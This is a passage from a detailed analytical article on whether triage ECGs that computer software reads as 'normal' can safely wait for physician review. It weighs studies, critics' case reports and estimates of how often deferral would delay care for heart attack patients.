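One of the Canadian patients is central to a dispute about how to judge the software. She was 68 and came in with chest pain that the researchers describe as atypical. The software read her ECG as normal. The emergency physician noticed ST elevation in leads that face the underside and left side of the heart, but recorded that it was concave and had no matching depression elsewhere, both somewhat reassuring signs. When her troponin came back positive, she went for emergency catheterization. A cardiologist who saw her the next day also noted slight ST elevation on the first ECG, and her final diagnosis was STEMI.

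The cardiologist who read the same ECG for the study did not have that information and called it normal. The computer's reading of the patient's ECG therefore counts as correct in the 98.7 percent agreement between the cardiologists and the computer. Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues call the patient's final diagnosis contentious because her first ECG did not meet the STEMI criteria.

McLaren, in *Chest pain and computer ‘normal’ ECG. Wait for troponin?*, thinks this is backwards. In his view, a patient with a blocked artery had a heart attack whatever the cardiologist wrote, and the software failed to detect it. Stephen Smith, in the same post, considers her ECG diagnostic of an OMI. In March 2025, McLaren, Meyers, Smith and Chartier argued in a letter to the journal, *What is the gold standard for ECG interpretation*, that the standard should be the patient's outcome. The Canadian team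 does not appear to have published a reply.

The critics are right that the 98.7 percent figure alone can't support a claim about safety, because the cardiologist and the software may both have been wrong about this woman.

Her case is weaker evidence for immediate review, though. A physician saw the elevation on her ECG but apparently did not send her for catheterization until the blood test came back. If the ECG had waited and a nurse had still drawn her blood at the same time, she might have reached the catheterization laboratory just as early. The case description that McLaren quotes does not show whether the physician's suspicion got her blood tested sooner, and it omits the angiogram result. Smith presumably knew the diagnosis when he read her ECG, which makes faint signs easier to see.

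The better argument comes from one of McLaren's own patients, a 50-year-old who had had chest pain for an hour. GE's software labeled the ECG normal, and the first troponin was 6 nanograms per litre (up to 26 is normal). The emergency physician saw the ECG immediately, recognised a blocked artery on the left side of the heart and called the catheterization team. The angiogram showed a 99 percent blockage with very little blood getting past it, and the next troponin was 4,000. A cardiologist who later read the ECG without knowing any of this wrote only "ST and T wave abnormality" and called it nonspecific.

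McLaren argues that the deferral studies would have counted the software's reading of this ECG as safe. That is true of studies that stop at the cardiologist's reading, but most of the larger ones went further. The Winters team would have counted the patient if the catheterization took place within four hours. Deutsch and colleagues would have found the discharge diagnosis of STEMI in the chart. The Canadian researchers would have recorded a change in care. In the North Carolina study, the result would have depended on two emergency physicians who read only the tracing, and they might have missed the diagnosis.

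Part of the criticism still holds. The Winters and Langlois-Carbonneau studies would count the patient only because an alert physician acted. If that physician had seen nothing, the catheterization might have happened the next day, after Winters's time limit, and Langlois-Carbonneau's team would have had no immediate change in care to record. The discharge diagnosis is less vulnerable to this problem, because the chart still records a heart attack that staff recognise late. Deutsch and colleagues say they chose the cardiologist's reading because it is the commonly accepted standard, and they acknowledge that their results do not directly address OMI.

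Outcomes are not a perfect standard either, because some heart attacks leave no sign on the first ECG that a physician at triage could have caught. *Angiographic prevalence of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026) covers patients with acute coronary syndrome but no ST elevation. Among those with a proven blockage, 29.6 percent had no ST or T wave change and no bundle branch block, a common conduction fault, on the first ECG. But the classification was coarse, and an expert might have found subtle signs on some of these ECGs.

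The critics have an interest of their own. McLaren's post cites a commercial AI program's reading as confirmation that the woman's ECG was abnormal, and Meyers and Smith wrote *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* with an employee of the company that makes the program. This doesn't affect the logic of their objection, but it is a reason to have other experts read the disputed ECGs.

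### Why the British reviewers asked for so much

Tabner and colleagues searched a year of records at the Royal Derby Hospital for computer-normal triage ECGs from patients without chest pain, and picked 40 at random. Two emergency physicians reviewed them without knowing anything about the patient, the computer's reading or the outcome. For 19 of the 40, at least one physician wanted a change in how triage staff managed the patient. The negative predictive value of a computer-normal reading was therefore 53 percent (21 of 40; confidence interval 37 to 67 percent). The researchers concluded that physicians should keep reviewing every triage ECG immediately.

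This result is hard to compare with the one patient in 222 in North Carolina because the emergency physicians there saw only the 13 ECGs that a cardiologist had already disputed. The study counted the other 209 as truly normal without either physician seeing them, whereas the Derby physicians saw all 40 of theirs. Both teams let one physician's opinion decide, so the North Carolina figure would almost certainly have been worse if its two reviewers had seen all 222.

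The Derby reviewers' requests included "review patient", "obtain blood gas" and "review old ECGs". Two of these were mainly requests for information that the study had withheld. At a real triage desk, a physician can ask the technician how old the patient is, what is wrong and whether the patient looks ill. A slightly odd T wave means little in a healthy 25-year-old with palpitations but more in a pale 70-year-old who has just fainted. A reviewer who doesn't know which patient the ECG came from has good reason to ask for someone to see the patient.

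The exercise also made such requests easy to make, because no other patient had to wait while the reviewer's instructions were carried out and nobody had to find a bed. The reviewers also knew they were meant to pick out ECGs that required action, which may have led them to expect some.

The two physicians rarely wanted a change for the same patient. The published percentages imply that, of 40 cases, both wanted a change in 5, only one did in 14, and neither did in 21. They therefore agreed on 26 cases, or 65 percent. If each had asked for a change in about 12 cases, they would have agreed 58 percent of the time by chance. The study reports a kappa of 0.17, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, which here is (65 − 58) / (100 − 58), or 0.17.

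Such weak agreement makes the physicians' opinions a poor standard for judging the software. If one physician's opinion is treated as the truth, then on the same reconstruction the computer's "normal" would be right for 28 of 40 ECGs (70 percent), and the other physician would be right in 21 of the 28 cases where he or she wanted no change (75 percent). By this measure, a physician who had looked at the ECG would predict a colleague's opinion barely better than the computer would.

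The result therefore gives little support to the recommendation Tabner and colleagues drew from it. If two physicians would respond differently to the same ECG, the patient's benefit from immediate review depends heavily on which one the technician finds. Physicians might agree more if they knew the patient's age and symptoms, but the study did not test this. It also excluded everyone with chest pain and did not link the reviewers' requests to outcomes, so it can't show whether waiting would have harmed any of the 19 patients.

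## Which heart attacks does the computer read as normal?

Studies that check normal readings start from ordinary triage patients, few of whom are having a heart attack. McLaren, Meyers, Smith and Chartier instead started from the heart attacks and looked back at how the computer had read the electrocardiograms. Their study, *Emergency department Code STEMI patients with initial electrocardiogram labeled "normal" by computer interpretation*, appeared online in 2023 and in print in 2024. It covers patients at two urban teaching hospitals from 2016 to 2022 whose suspected STEMI led the emergency department to call the catheterization team.

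In *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion*, Kusterbeck reports 536 such calls that led to an angiogram. In 394 of them, the angiogram showed a culprit lesion, the blockage responsible for the heart attack. Sixteen of those patients (4.1 percent) had a first ECG that the software labeled "normal" or "otherwise normal". Because the numbers are small, the true figure could be from about 2.5 to 6.5 percent. The sixteen cases work out to roughly one patient a year in each department.

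The 4.1 percent is a share of heart attacks, not of normal readings, so it doesn't contradict an NPV above 99 percent.

Ten of the 16 went to catheterization without the computer labeling any of their ECGs a STEMI, McLaren explains in *Four patients with chest pain and 'normal' ECG*. Physicians acted on ECG changes they saw themselves, on pain that treatment didn't relieve, or on an ultrasound that showed part of the heart wall moving poorly. Kusterbeck counts 18 calls for catheterization after a normal first reading, so only two of these patients had no culprit lesion, compared with 27 percent in the other 518 calls. This doesn't show that physicians read these ECGs especially well, because some of the 18 calls came hours into the visit, when they had more information.

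### Did early recognition save two and a half hours?

Emergency physicians recognised six of the 16 heart attacks from the first ECG. These six patients reached catheterization a mean of 80 minutes after arrival, compared with 238 minutes for the other ten. A patient can lose a lot of heart muscle in that extra time.

The study compares ECGs that physicians recognised with ECGs that they didn't, rather than ECGs that a physician saw immediately with ECGs that waited, so the whole gap shouldn't be credited to immediate review. Physicians probably did look at some of the ten and notice nothing, and deferring review would have done those patients little harm.

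The missed ECGs may also have been subtler. Larger changes are easier for the emergency physician to spot and make it easier to persuade a cardiologist to come, so the six patients might have reached catheterization sooner than the ten even if every first ECG had waited for review. The groups are also so small that one patient can change the average a lot. If one of the ten took ten hours, that patient would account for 60 minutes of the group's 238-minute average.

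McLaren has described seven of the 16 patients on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, four in that post and three in *Three patients with chest pain and “normal” ECGs* (McLaren, 2024).

| Main changes on the first ECG | Recognised from it? | Minutes to catheterization | Angiogram | Peak troponin (ng/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight ST elevation and large T waves over the front of the heart | No | 145 | Front artery 100% blocked | Over 50,000 |
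| Slight ST elevation in a lead facing the upper left side, with depression opposite | Yes | 95 | Side branch 99% blocked | 13,280 |
| Slight ST elevation in leads facing the underside, with depression opposite | Yes | 52 | Right artery 100% blocked | 7,875 |
| ST depression in two chest leads | Yes | 91 | Side branch 100% blocked | 46,226 |
| Bulging ST segment and bulky T wave in one chest lead | No | 202 | Front artery 100% blocked | 19,049 |
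| Small two-part T wave in a lead facing the upper left side | Yes | 118 | Front artery 95% blocked | 11,894 |
| Large T waves in three chest leads | Yes | 44 | Not reported | Over 50,000 |

The five recognised patients in the table took 400 minutes in total. The mean for all six recognised patients was 80.2 minutes, which makes a total of 481, so the sixth took about 81 minutes. All six therefore arrived within two hours. The same calculation for the missed group gives a mean of about 254 minutes for the eight patients not in the table, which is longer than either of the two listed patients took.

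The seven are not a fair sample. Physicians in the study recognised only six of the 16 heart attacks, but five of those six are among the seven, so a reader of the blog could easily think that emergency physicians usually catch such heart attacks. These physicians may have been better than most at recognising them, since Kusterbeck mentions that McLaren had been auditing STEMI calls and running a project to speed up the diagnosis.

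In a comment on McLaren's post, Ken Grauer, one of the blog's editors, writes that he took less than five seconds per ECG to see that the first four patients in the table needed prompt catheterization. But he had reason to expect a blocked artery, because the post was about normal readings that can't be trusted, and such posts on the blog usually describe one. A physician at triage sees many ordinary ECGs for each one like these.

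### Two patients with the same blocked artery

The fifth and sixth patients in the table both had acute chest pain and a blockage in the artery that supplies the front of the heart. The software read their first ECGs as normal, and so did a cardiologist who later read them without knowing the outcome.

In the first of these patients, the ST segment was slightly raised in V1 and V2, two leads on the front of the chest. In V2 it also bulged upward, and the T wave was bulky for the small QRS spike. Nobody acted on these signs, and a physician saw the patient only after the first troponin came back at 100 nanograms per litre, well above the normal range. On a second ECG the T waves had begun to turn upside down, a sign that blood was flowing again. The tracing still did not meet the STEMI criteria, but a cardiologist agreed to an emergency angiogram. By then the artery had closed completely.

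The other patient's first ECG showed even subtler changes. In aVL, a lead that faces the upper left side of the heart, the T wave had a small rise and a small dip, and the leads facing the heart's underside showed roughly the reverse. The emergency physician found this suspicious but not conclusive and asked for another ECG. Thirty minutes later the changes were obvious, and the software printed a STEMI warning.

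McLaren thinks this heart attack would have been much worse if nobody had interrupted the physician. That is plausible, because the software could give its warning only after somebody recorded a second ECG. But a standing rule to repeat the ECG after half an hour in patients with chest pain would also have caught it. For the patient whose artery had closed completely, immediate review either didn't happen or didn't help.

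Cases like these prove that the software can call an electrocardiogram normal when an alert physician can see a heart attack on it, but they don't show how often this happens. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog had collected 51 of them by March 2024, from many hospitals over many years, and nobody knows how many correct normal readings the same machines printed in that time. *Obstructive myocardial infarction with normal automated ECG interpretation* (Herzog and Scavelli, 2024) describes another from a hospital on Long Island, so the blog's contributors aren't the only people who find this error. In the blog's post *How unreliable are computer algorithms in the Diagnosis of STEMI?*, Smith himself grants that one can trust a normal reading "most of the time".

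The blog gives one count with a denominator, from an unfinished comparison that Smith mentions in *Just a few cases that the computer called "normal"*. Another manufacturer's program, Veritas, labeled 364 ECGs normal, and five of those ECGs (1.4 percent) were emergencies. Smith doesn't say what counted as an emergency or where the ECGs came from.

### Blocked arteries that never count as STEMI

The seven-year study includes only patients for whom somebody called the catheterization team. If a patient with a blocked artery has an ECG that looks normal to everyone, the hospital will probably admit that patient with a "non-STEMI" heart attack and do the angiogram later, and the patient will not be among the 394. A normal computer reading makes this delay more likely, so the study tends to leave out patients whose blocked arteries the computer missed. McLaren therefore calls the 4 percent an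 underestimate.

*Evidence for Electrocardiographic Patterns Identifying Acute Coronary Occlusion* (Grimes and Maria, 2026) reports that a quarter to a third of patients with a non-STEMI heart attack have a completely blocked artery, and that these patients wait on average more than 30 hours for an angiogram. The STEMI criteria detect only 44 to 72 percent of acute blockages. The problem is hard to see in hospital records because the diagnosis usually stays "non-STEMI" whatever the angiogram shows. In a study the review cites, McLaren and colleagues found that 32 percent of patients discharged with that diagnosis met the definition of occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI).

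It is unknown how many of them had a first ECG that the computer read as normal, but the share may be small. On Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, Smith writes that he expects most of the subtle heart attacks that software misses to carry a label such as "nonspecific" ST or T wave abnormality. Those ECGs would still go to a physician immediately if only normal ones could wait. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* reports similar evidence from ambulance ECGs. The software missed 42 of 100 STEMIs, but the wrong statements it printed most often were that the signal was too poor to interpret and that the ECG was abnormal.

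Some of the blocked arteries may also have been old. Many of the studies that Grimes and Maria reviewed don't report how researchers told a fresh blockage from one that had been there for years. So 4.1 percent is probably too low for blocked arteries as a whole, but nobody can say by how much.

### What fixed thresholds leave out

A blocked artery can change the ECG in ways that the STEMI thresholds don't capture.

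A normal T wave is a low, lopsided hill after the QRS spike. When an artery has just closed, it can swell into a **hyperacute T wave**, which is broad, symmetrical and sometimes taller than the spike. No single height separates normal from hyperacute, because the T wave has to be judged in proportion to the spike. A 6-millimetre T wave is unremarkable beside a 20-millimetre spike but alarming beside a 4-millimetre one. A rule about ST elevation doesn't measure the T wave.

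The last patient in the table had this pattern. The physician noticed it and asked for another ECG immediately, which showed clearer changes, and the patient reached catheterization in 44 minutes. The first troponin was only 4 nanograms per litre, well within the normal range, although it later rose above 50,000. *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* (Mills, Newby and colleagues, 2026) reports that about one in six patients with ST elevation have an early troponin that is still below the diagnostic threshold.

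**Slight ST elevation with reciprocal changes** is a small rise in the ST segment in some leads with a dip in leads on the opposite side of the heart, which record the same injury with opposite signs. For example, when the segment rises in the leads facing the underside of the heart, it tends to dip in aVL. A rise of half a millimetre means little alone, but a blocked artery is much more likely if the segment has also dipped in the opposite lead. The STEMI thresholds include only the rise. GE's program also takes the dip into account, but it still misses the pattern when both changes are faint enough.

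*Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* found reciprocal changes in 81 percent, slight ST elevation in 81 percent and hyperacute T waves in 72 percent of 57 computer-normal ECGs from patients with a proven OMI. The series includes only heart attacks that Smith recognised on the ECG, so it omits blockages that leave other signs or none. Four of the ECGs met the full STEMI criteria, which software should detect reliably, but the computer still read them as normal.

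**Posterior infarction** damages the back of the heart, where a standard ECG has no electrodes. Chest leads V1 to V4, on the front, record the injury upside down, so the ST segment shows depression instead of elevation. A criterion that requires elevation can't detect this. GE's program flags ST depression only when it exceeds half a millimetre in two leads, so when the program reads a posterior infarction as normal, the depression is presumably smaller than that or confined to one lead.

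A technician can check for a posterior heart attack by moving electrodes to the patient's back. Half a millimetre of ST elevation in any one of the back leads is enough for the diagnosis, according to *Pitfalls in Electrocardiographic Diagnosis of Acute Coronary Syndrome in Low-Risk Chest Pain*. The fourth patient in the table had this test after the emergency physician noticed ST depression in V2 and V3. The back leads showed mild elevation, which the machine labelled nonspecific, but the angiogram showed a completely blocked artery.

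Posterior infarction usually comes with damage to the underside or side of the heart, which other leads may show. *Pitfalls* gives an estimate that only about 5 percent of posterior infarctions occur alone. Physicians who look for ST depression in the front leads will also miss many posterior infarctions. Grimes and Maria found two studies of this sign in patients without ST elevation. It was present in only 20 to 27 percent of those with a blocked artery, and rarely in those without one.

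The software already raises many false alarms, and lowering its thresholds to catch more heart attacks would add to them. A Japanese task force sorted 1,524 faulty computer readings for its *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* and found that overdiagnosis was the most common fault. In one example, the computer diagnosed an acute heart attack in a healthy 37-year-old at a medical check-up for work.

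The other remedy is to add rules for the missing patterns, but experts haven't defined those patterns precisely. Grimes and Maria looked for measurable definitions. Excluding ECGs with a conduction fault or a pacemaker, for which good criteria exist, they found one in only 13 of 58 sets of data. The rest relied on words such as "subtle", "prominent" or "hyperacute". A physician can learn to recognise a bulky T wave from examples, but a programmer writing if-then rules needs a number. Without numbers, it is also hard to test the critics' claim that these ECGs are plainly abnormal, because another reader may not see the same abnormality.

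### What an older ECG adds

ECGs vary among healthy people, and an old heart attack can leave permanent ST elevation, so a faint change is hard to judge from one tracing. If the patient has an earlier ECG on file, the physician can compare the two to see whether the change is new.

McLaren, in *Chest pain and a computer 'normal' ECG*, describes a 55-year-old with two hours of chest pain, a heart attack ten years earlier and a stent in the right coronary artery. The triage ECG showed slight ST elevation and bulky T waves in the leads facing the underside of the heart, with ST depression in aVL. GE's software and a cardiologist both called it normal. An ECG from a few years after the earlier heart attack was almost flat in the same leads, so the changes were new and the old attack did not explain the elevation.

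Nobody made the comparison in time. The patient waited two hours, until the first troponin came back at 450. The pain had gone by then, and the software read a second ECG as normal too. On the second tracing, the T waves were smaller and the depression in aVL had disappeared, probably because the artery had reopened by itself. The hospital admitted the patient with a non-STEMI heart attack. The angiogram showed a clot filling 90 percent of the old stent, and an ultrasound showed new weakness in the underside of the heart.

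This patient would not be among the 394 in the seven-year study, because nobody called the emergency team. McLaren adds that Deutsch and colleagues would have counted the computer's reading as valid, but their search of the discharge diagnoses would have found this patient.

An older ECG can also prevent a false alarm by showing that a worrying elevation has been there for years. But it helps the triage physician only if somebody finds it. When a technician hands a busy physician only the new tracing, the physician has a harder judgement to make than McLaren does on the blog, where he has both tracings in front of him.

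### Dangers other than a blocked artery

The computer can also read an electrocardiogram as normal when the patient has another serious condition. McLaren (2024) presents several such conditions in a set of teaching cases for Emergency Medicine Cases, and a delay would matter more for some than for others.

One patient, a 40-year-old with diabetes, came in feeling weak. The ECG showed narrow, pointed T waves, which suggest too much potassium in the blood. The potassium level was 6.5 millimoles per litre, high enough to cause a dangerous heart rhythm, and the T waves returned to normal on a later ECG. Prompt treatment matters, but most of the patients with high potassium in the study by Winters and colleagues had no ECG changes that suggested it, so an early blood test would probably find more of them than an early review of the ECG.

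A 50-year-old had palpitations, which stopped before the ECG. The tracing showed pre-excitation, in which an extra strand of conducting tissue carries the signal from the upper chambers to the lower chambers early. The gap after the P wave is short, and the QRS spike begins with a slurred slope instead of a sharp edge. People with this condition can have attacks of very fast heartbeat. Since the attack was over, a physician's review an hour or two later would probably have been just as useful. The greater risk is that the treating physician trusts the computer's reading and sends the patient home undiagnosed, which could happen whether or not the review is delayed.

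Waiting would be more worrying for a 65-year-old who had fainted. The ST segment in lead V1 started high and sloped down into an upside-down T wave. This is the Brugada pattern, a sign of an electrical disorder that can stop the heart without warning. When a patient has just fainted, it is a reason to put them in a bed with a heart monitor. No troponin or potassium result would reveal the danger, so if the ECG waits, the patient may well sit unmonitored in the waiting room until a physician reads it.

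## How often would waiting delay the care of a patient who needs it?

Supporters of deferral say that at least 99 percent of computer-normal readings are safe. Critics reply that the first reading was normal in about 4 percent of the heart attacks in the seven-year review. Both can be right, because the 99 percent is a share of normal readings and the 4 percent is a share of heart attacks.

The 97 percent lower limit for the NPV in the North Carolina study means that up to 3 percent of the ECGs read as normal could show a significant abnormality. A post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, *Should Emergency Physicians be interrupted by ECGs that are read as “Normal”*, mistakenly takes the limit to mean that the computer may well miss 3 percent of significant abnormalities.

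Neither percentage tells a hospital how often deferral would delay someone's treatment. For that we need to apply both to the same patients.

### Ten thousand triage ECGs

Suppose a department records 10,000 triage ECGs. If 0.57 percent show a STEMI, as REBEL EM reports for the North Carolina study, that is 57 patients. If the software labels 4.1 percent of these 57 ECGs normal or otherwise normal, as in the seven-year review, it misses 2.3 of them. In Massachusetts, 44.9 percent of all triage ECGs got one of those two labels, which would be 4,490 ECGs in this department.

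| | STEMI | No STEMI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or otherwise normal | 2.3 | 4,487.7 | 4,490 |
| Any other reading | 54.7 | 5,455.3 | 5,510 |
| Total | 57 | 9,943 | 10,000 |

About one in 1,900 of the normal readings therefore belongs to a patient with a STEMI, so the NPV is 99.95 percent. The same table also gives the critics' 4 percent, which is 2.3 out of 57.

Immediate review would not identify all of these patients. Physicians in the seven-year review recognised 37.5 percent of such heart attacks from the first ECG, and at that rate immediate review would find 0.9 of the 2.3. A department would therefore have to review about 5,100 normal readings immediately to find one heart attack sooner.

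At half a minute each, 5,100 reviews would take physicians about 40 hours, and technicians would spend about 240 hours carrying the ECGs. Observers in Los Angeles found that 48 percent of reviews interrupted another task. At that rate, physicians would be interrupted about 2,400 times. Whether one earlier diagnosis is worth this depends on how much harm the interruptions do, which nobody has measured.

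The Massachusetts department probably records about 17 ECGs a day with one of the two labels. At that rate, deferral would delay recognition of one heart attack about every ten months. As a rough check, the seven-year review found that physicians at two departments recognised six of these heart attacks, or about one every 28 months per department. The two estimates are reasonably close, given that the departments may differ in size.

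The delay would last only until a physician saw the patient or something else, such as a troponin result or worsening pain, alerted staff. Some of these patients would die even with prompt treatment. Karpman reports in *How Valuable is the Initial ECG Recorded in the ED?* that 5.7 percent of heart attack patients with a normal first ECG died in hospital, compared with 11.5 percent of those whose first ECG showed the heart attack. If delay caused every death in the first group, waiting would cause about one death per 90,000 normal readings. This estimate is rough because the patients had their heart attacks between 1994 and 2000 and many of them probably did not have a blocked artery. It also counts only deaths, and survivors can be left with heart failure.

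### How far to trust the example

The example combines figures from different hospitals, and two of them are based on very few patients. Six recognised heart attacks out of 16 is compatible with a true share of about 15 to 65 percent. That uncertainty alone would put the number of reviews between about 3,000 and 12,600.

The 0.57 percent comes from only five STEMIs, but larger studies give similar figures. *Performance of Emergency Department Screening Criteria for an Early ECG* (Yiadom, Baugh and colleagues, 2017) counted 355 STEMIs among 51,815 patients who had an ECG within 15 minutes of arrival at seven US emergency departments, or 0.69 percent. *Maximizing Equity in Acute Coronary Syndrome Screening across Sociodemographic Characteristics of Patients* (Bunney, Bloos and colleagues, 2023) covered 279,132 visits at Stanford. Staff recorded an ECG within ten minutes for 22 percent of the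 patients, and these included 85 percent of the 225 STEMIs, so patients with STEMIs accounted for 0.31 percent of the early ECGs. The charge per STEMI in the Detroit study, *The utility of the triage electrocardiogram*, implies 0.23 percent.

| Where the STEMI rate comes from | STEMI among early ECGs | Normal readings per missed STEMI | Reviews per STEMI found sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit, estimated | 0.23% | 4,800 | 12,700 |
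| Stanford | 0.31% | 3,500 | 9,400 |
| North Carolina | 0.57% | 1,900 | 5,100 |
| Seven US departments together | 0.69% | 1,600 | 4,300 |
| Highest of the seven | 5.06% | 220 | 580 |

The last row comes from a department that recorded early ECGs for only 3 percent of its adult patients, while the other six recorded them for 8 to 19 percent. It also had the most STEMIs for its size. A hospital that chooses carefully who gets an ECG therefore has fewer normal readings to defer, but deferring each one carries more risk. The software would probably also label fewer than 44.9 percent of such patients' ECGs normal, so the row is only a rough guide.

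### Why the Canadian figure is so much higher

Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues found that care changed for three of 1,051 patients with normal readings, or one in 350. That is nearly 15 times the rate of one in 5,100 from the example. The one in 5,100 is the fairer figure to compare with because care usually changes only when a physician notices something.

The two figures differ partly because they count different things. The example includes only patients with a STEMI call and a proven blockage. The Canadian team counted any relevant change in care, including a patient who went to the resuscitation area and had an angiogram the next day. Another of the team's three patients, the 68-year-old woman, went for catheterization only after her troponin came back positive. That leaves one patient whose ECG may have led directly to emergency catheterization, or about one in 1,050.

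Chance could account for the rest if we accept this narrower count. At a true rate of one in 5,100, a study of 1,051 patients would include at least one such patient about 19 percent of the time. Only about one in 800 studies of that size would include three, so chance can't plausibly explain the full count.

The example also leaves out heart attacks with a blocked artery that don't meet the STEMI criteria. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* estimates that the United States has 300,000 STEMIs and at least 170,000 of these other heart attacks a year. At that ratio, there would be about 32 of them in addition to our 57 STEMIs.

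Nobody knows how many of the 32 the computer would read as normal. If it read 7.9 percent of them as normal, the share of all heart attacks with a normal first ECG in the older registry, the total would rise from 2.3 missed patients to 4.9, or one in about 900 normal readings. In *Angiographic prevalence of occlusion myocardial infarction*, 29.6 percent of patients with this kind of blockage had a first ECG classed as normal. At that rate, the total would be 11.9 missed patients, or one in about 380 normal readings. The classification in that study was coarse, though, and *Artificial Intelligence Detection* argues that even 7.9 percent is too high for arteries that stay blocked.

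These figures also count patients with something to find, and physicians would probably recognise fewer than 37.5 percent of the subtler cases. The true rate of useful early recognition therefore probably lies between the example and the Canadian figure. In a department the size of the one in Massachusetts, waiting would then delay care for between one patient every three weeks and one every ten months.

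### Why an NPV of 99 percent proves little

An NPV is high mainly because the condition is rare. In our example, printing "normal" at random would have an NPV of 99.43 percent, so the software's 99.95 percent looks like a trivial improvement.

Yiadom and colleagues found a real example of the same problem when they studied how well each department's rules for early ECGs picked out patients with a STEMI. One department's rules missed 14 of 43 such patients, while another's missed 2 of 59. Both had an NPV of 99.99 percent, because almost none of the patients the rules passed over had a STEMI. The researchers had expected this and ranked the departments by the share of STEMIs missed rather than by NPV.

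The software does much better than a random label. It prints "normal" or "otherwise normal" on 44.9 percent of all ECGs but on only 4.1 percent of those from patients with a STEMI. A normal reading therefore lowers the risk of a STEMI by a factor of about 11 (44.9 divided by 4.1). In our example, the risk falls from one in 175 to one in 1,900, while patients with any other reading have a risk of about one in 100.

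An elevenfold reduction is useful for deciding whom a physician should see first, but it doesn't make a high-risk patient safe. The estimate also depends heavily on the 16 patients in the seven-year review. With so few patients, the true share of STEMIs that the computer reads as normal could be 6.5 percent, which would make the reduction about sevenfold.

### What the cohorts were large enough to find

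The next table shows the expected number of STEMIs among the normal readings in each of the four larger studies. One column assumes the label is worthless, and the next uses the example's rate of one in 1,900.

| Study | Normal readings | Expected with a random label | Expected at 1 in 1,900 | Chance of finding none at 1 in 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 222 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 89% |
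| Winters and colleagues | 989 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 59% |
| Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues | 1,051 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 58% |
| Deutsch and colleagues | 2,275 | 13.0 | 1.2 | 30% |

The Massachusetts study found no STEMIs among the electrocardiograms the computer labeled normal, and it is large enough to show that STEMIs are less common among electrocardiograms with that label. If the label were random, 13 STEMIs would be expected, and the chance of finding none would be about two in a million. Even at Detroit's lower rate of heart attacks, the chance would be only about one in 200.

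But none of the studies is large enough to show how rare the misses are. When a study finds no cases, the highest rate compatible with its result is roughly 3.7 divided by the number of readings. That limit is one in 60 for Hughes and colleagues, one in 270 for the Winters study and about one in 600 for Deutsch and colleagues. Combining the three studies gives about one in 940, which is still twice the rate in the example.

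The researchers aimed for less precision than this question needs. Deutsch and colleagues planned for 3,000 ECGs so that their estimates would be accurate to within two percentage points, or one patient in 50, which is nearly 40 times the rate they were trying to detect. The North Carolina team wanted a lower limit above 99 percent, but a random label would exceed 99 percent if STEMI were the only condition that mattered. Their target is somewhat more sensible because their outcome also included other findings that would change care at triage.

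JournalFeed, which summarises research for clinicians, similarly criticises the reassuring studies, calling their populations small and relatively low-risk. Its reviewer plans to keep reading ECGs promptly regardless of the computer's interpretation.

The four studies together contain 4,537 normal readings. At the example's rate, we would expect 2.4 missed heart attacks among them. The studies found three patients whose care changed, all in Canada, which is about one in 1,500 readings (confidence interval one in 7,300 to one in 520). The agreement is encouraging but is weak evidence, because the studies measured different outcomes and the Canadian and Massachusetts results are not very consistent with each other.

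### The same label on two different patients

An average doesn't show the large differences between patients. MDedge's *Rule Predicts Which ED Patients Need an Immediate ECG* describes a study of more than three million emergency visits in North Carolina, in which age was the strongest predictor of STEMI. Chest pain is a less reliable sign of STEMI in older people. More than 90 percent of STEMI patients under 50 had it, compared with only 53 percent of those aged 80 or over.

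We can estimate the risk of a STEMI for a patient over 80 with chest pain by combining these figures with the Stanford ones. At Stanford, about 120 in every 10,000 patients over 80 had an acute coronary syndrome. If 16 percent of these were STEMIs, as among Stanford patients of all ages, about 19 patients would have a STEMI, and about 10 of them would have chest pain. Only 600 of the 10,000 came in with chest pain, so their risk is about 1.7 percent.

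Bunney and colleagues found one STEMI among patients aged 18 to 29 in their study, which is too few to properly estimate the risk for a patient under 30 without chest pain. One in 10,000 is probably a high guess for someone that age who gets an ECG for palpitations. The table applies the elevenfold reduction to each patient.

| Patient | Risk of STEMI before the ECG | Risk after a normal reading | Reviews per STEMI found sooner |
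|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, no chest pain | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 290,000 |
| Average triage patient | 1 in 175 | 1 in 1,900 | 5,100 |
| Over 80, chest pain | 1 in 60 | 1 in 630 | 1,700 |

The older patient with a normal reading has about 170 times the risk of the younger one. The real difference may be larger, because the software labels older people's ECGs abnormal more often, even when they are not having a heart attack. If it labeled only 20 percent of these ECGs normal and still missed 4.1 percent of STEMIs, a normal reading would reduce the odds about fivefold, and the older patient's risk would be one in 280.

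A hospital could therefore defer normal readings for most patients and keep immediate review for those at higher risk, such as patients 60 or older with chest pain. In the Massachusetts study, a quarter of the patients were 60 or older and 58 percent had an ECG for chest pain. If chest pain was equally common at all ages, about 15 percent of the normal readings came from this group. Reviewing those immediately would keep about 85 percent of the reduction in interruptions. The hospital might also immediately review normal readings for everyone over 80, since nearly half of STEMI patients that old don't report chest pain.

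### How large a decisive study would have to be

Hospitals would first have to decide what rate of missed heart attacks they could accept. Suppose they chose one in 1,000 normal readings, and the true rate was one in 1,900. A study would then need about 30,000 normal readings to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a rate above the limit. To get that many, the Massachusetts department would have to record about 67,000 triage ECGs, which would take nearly five years. Ten departments of that size could record them in six months.

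The researchers would have to follow every patient for about 30 days, including those who went home or left without seeing a physician. They would need records from other hospitals and death registers, because a patient whose heart attack was missed might go elsewhere. They would also need the angiograms of patients diagnosed with non-STEMI. Someone who had not seen the computer's reading should decide which of those patients had an acutely blocked artery.

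Such a study would count the misses but not measure the harm from waiting. A trial could do that by assigning some departments to deferral and others to immediate review, then comparing the time to catheterization in patients whose first ECG was read as normal. Each group would need about 58,000 normal readings to include even 30 patients with a STEMI, and far more to detect a difference in deaths.

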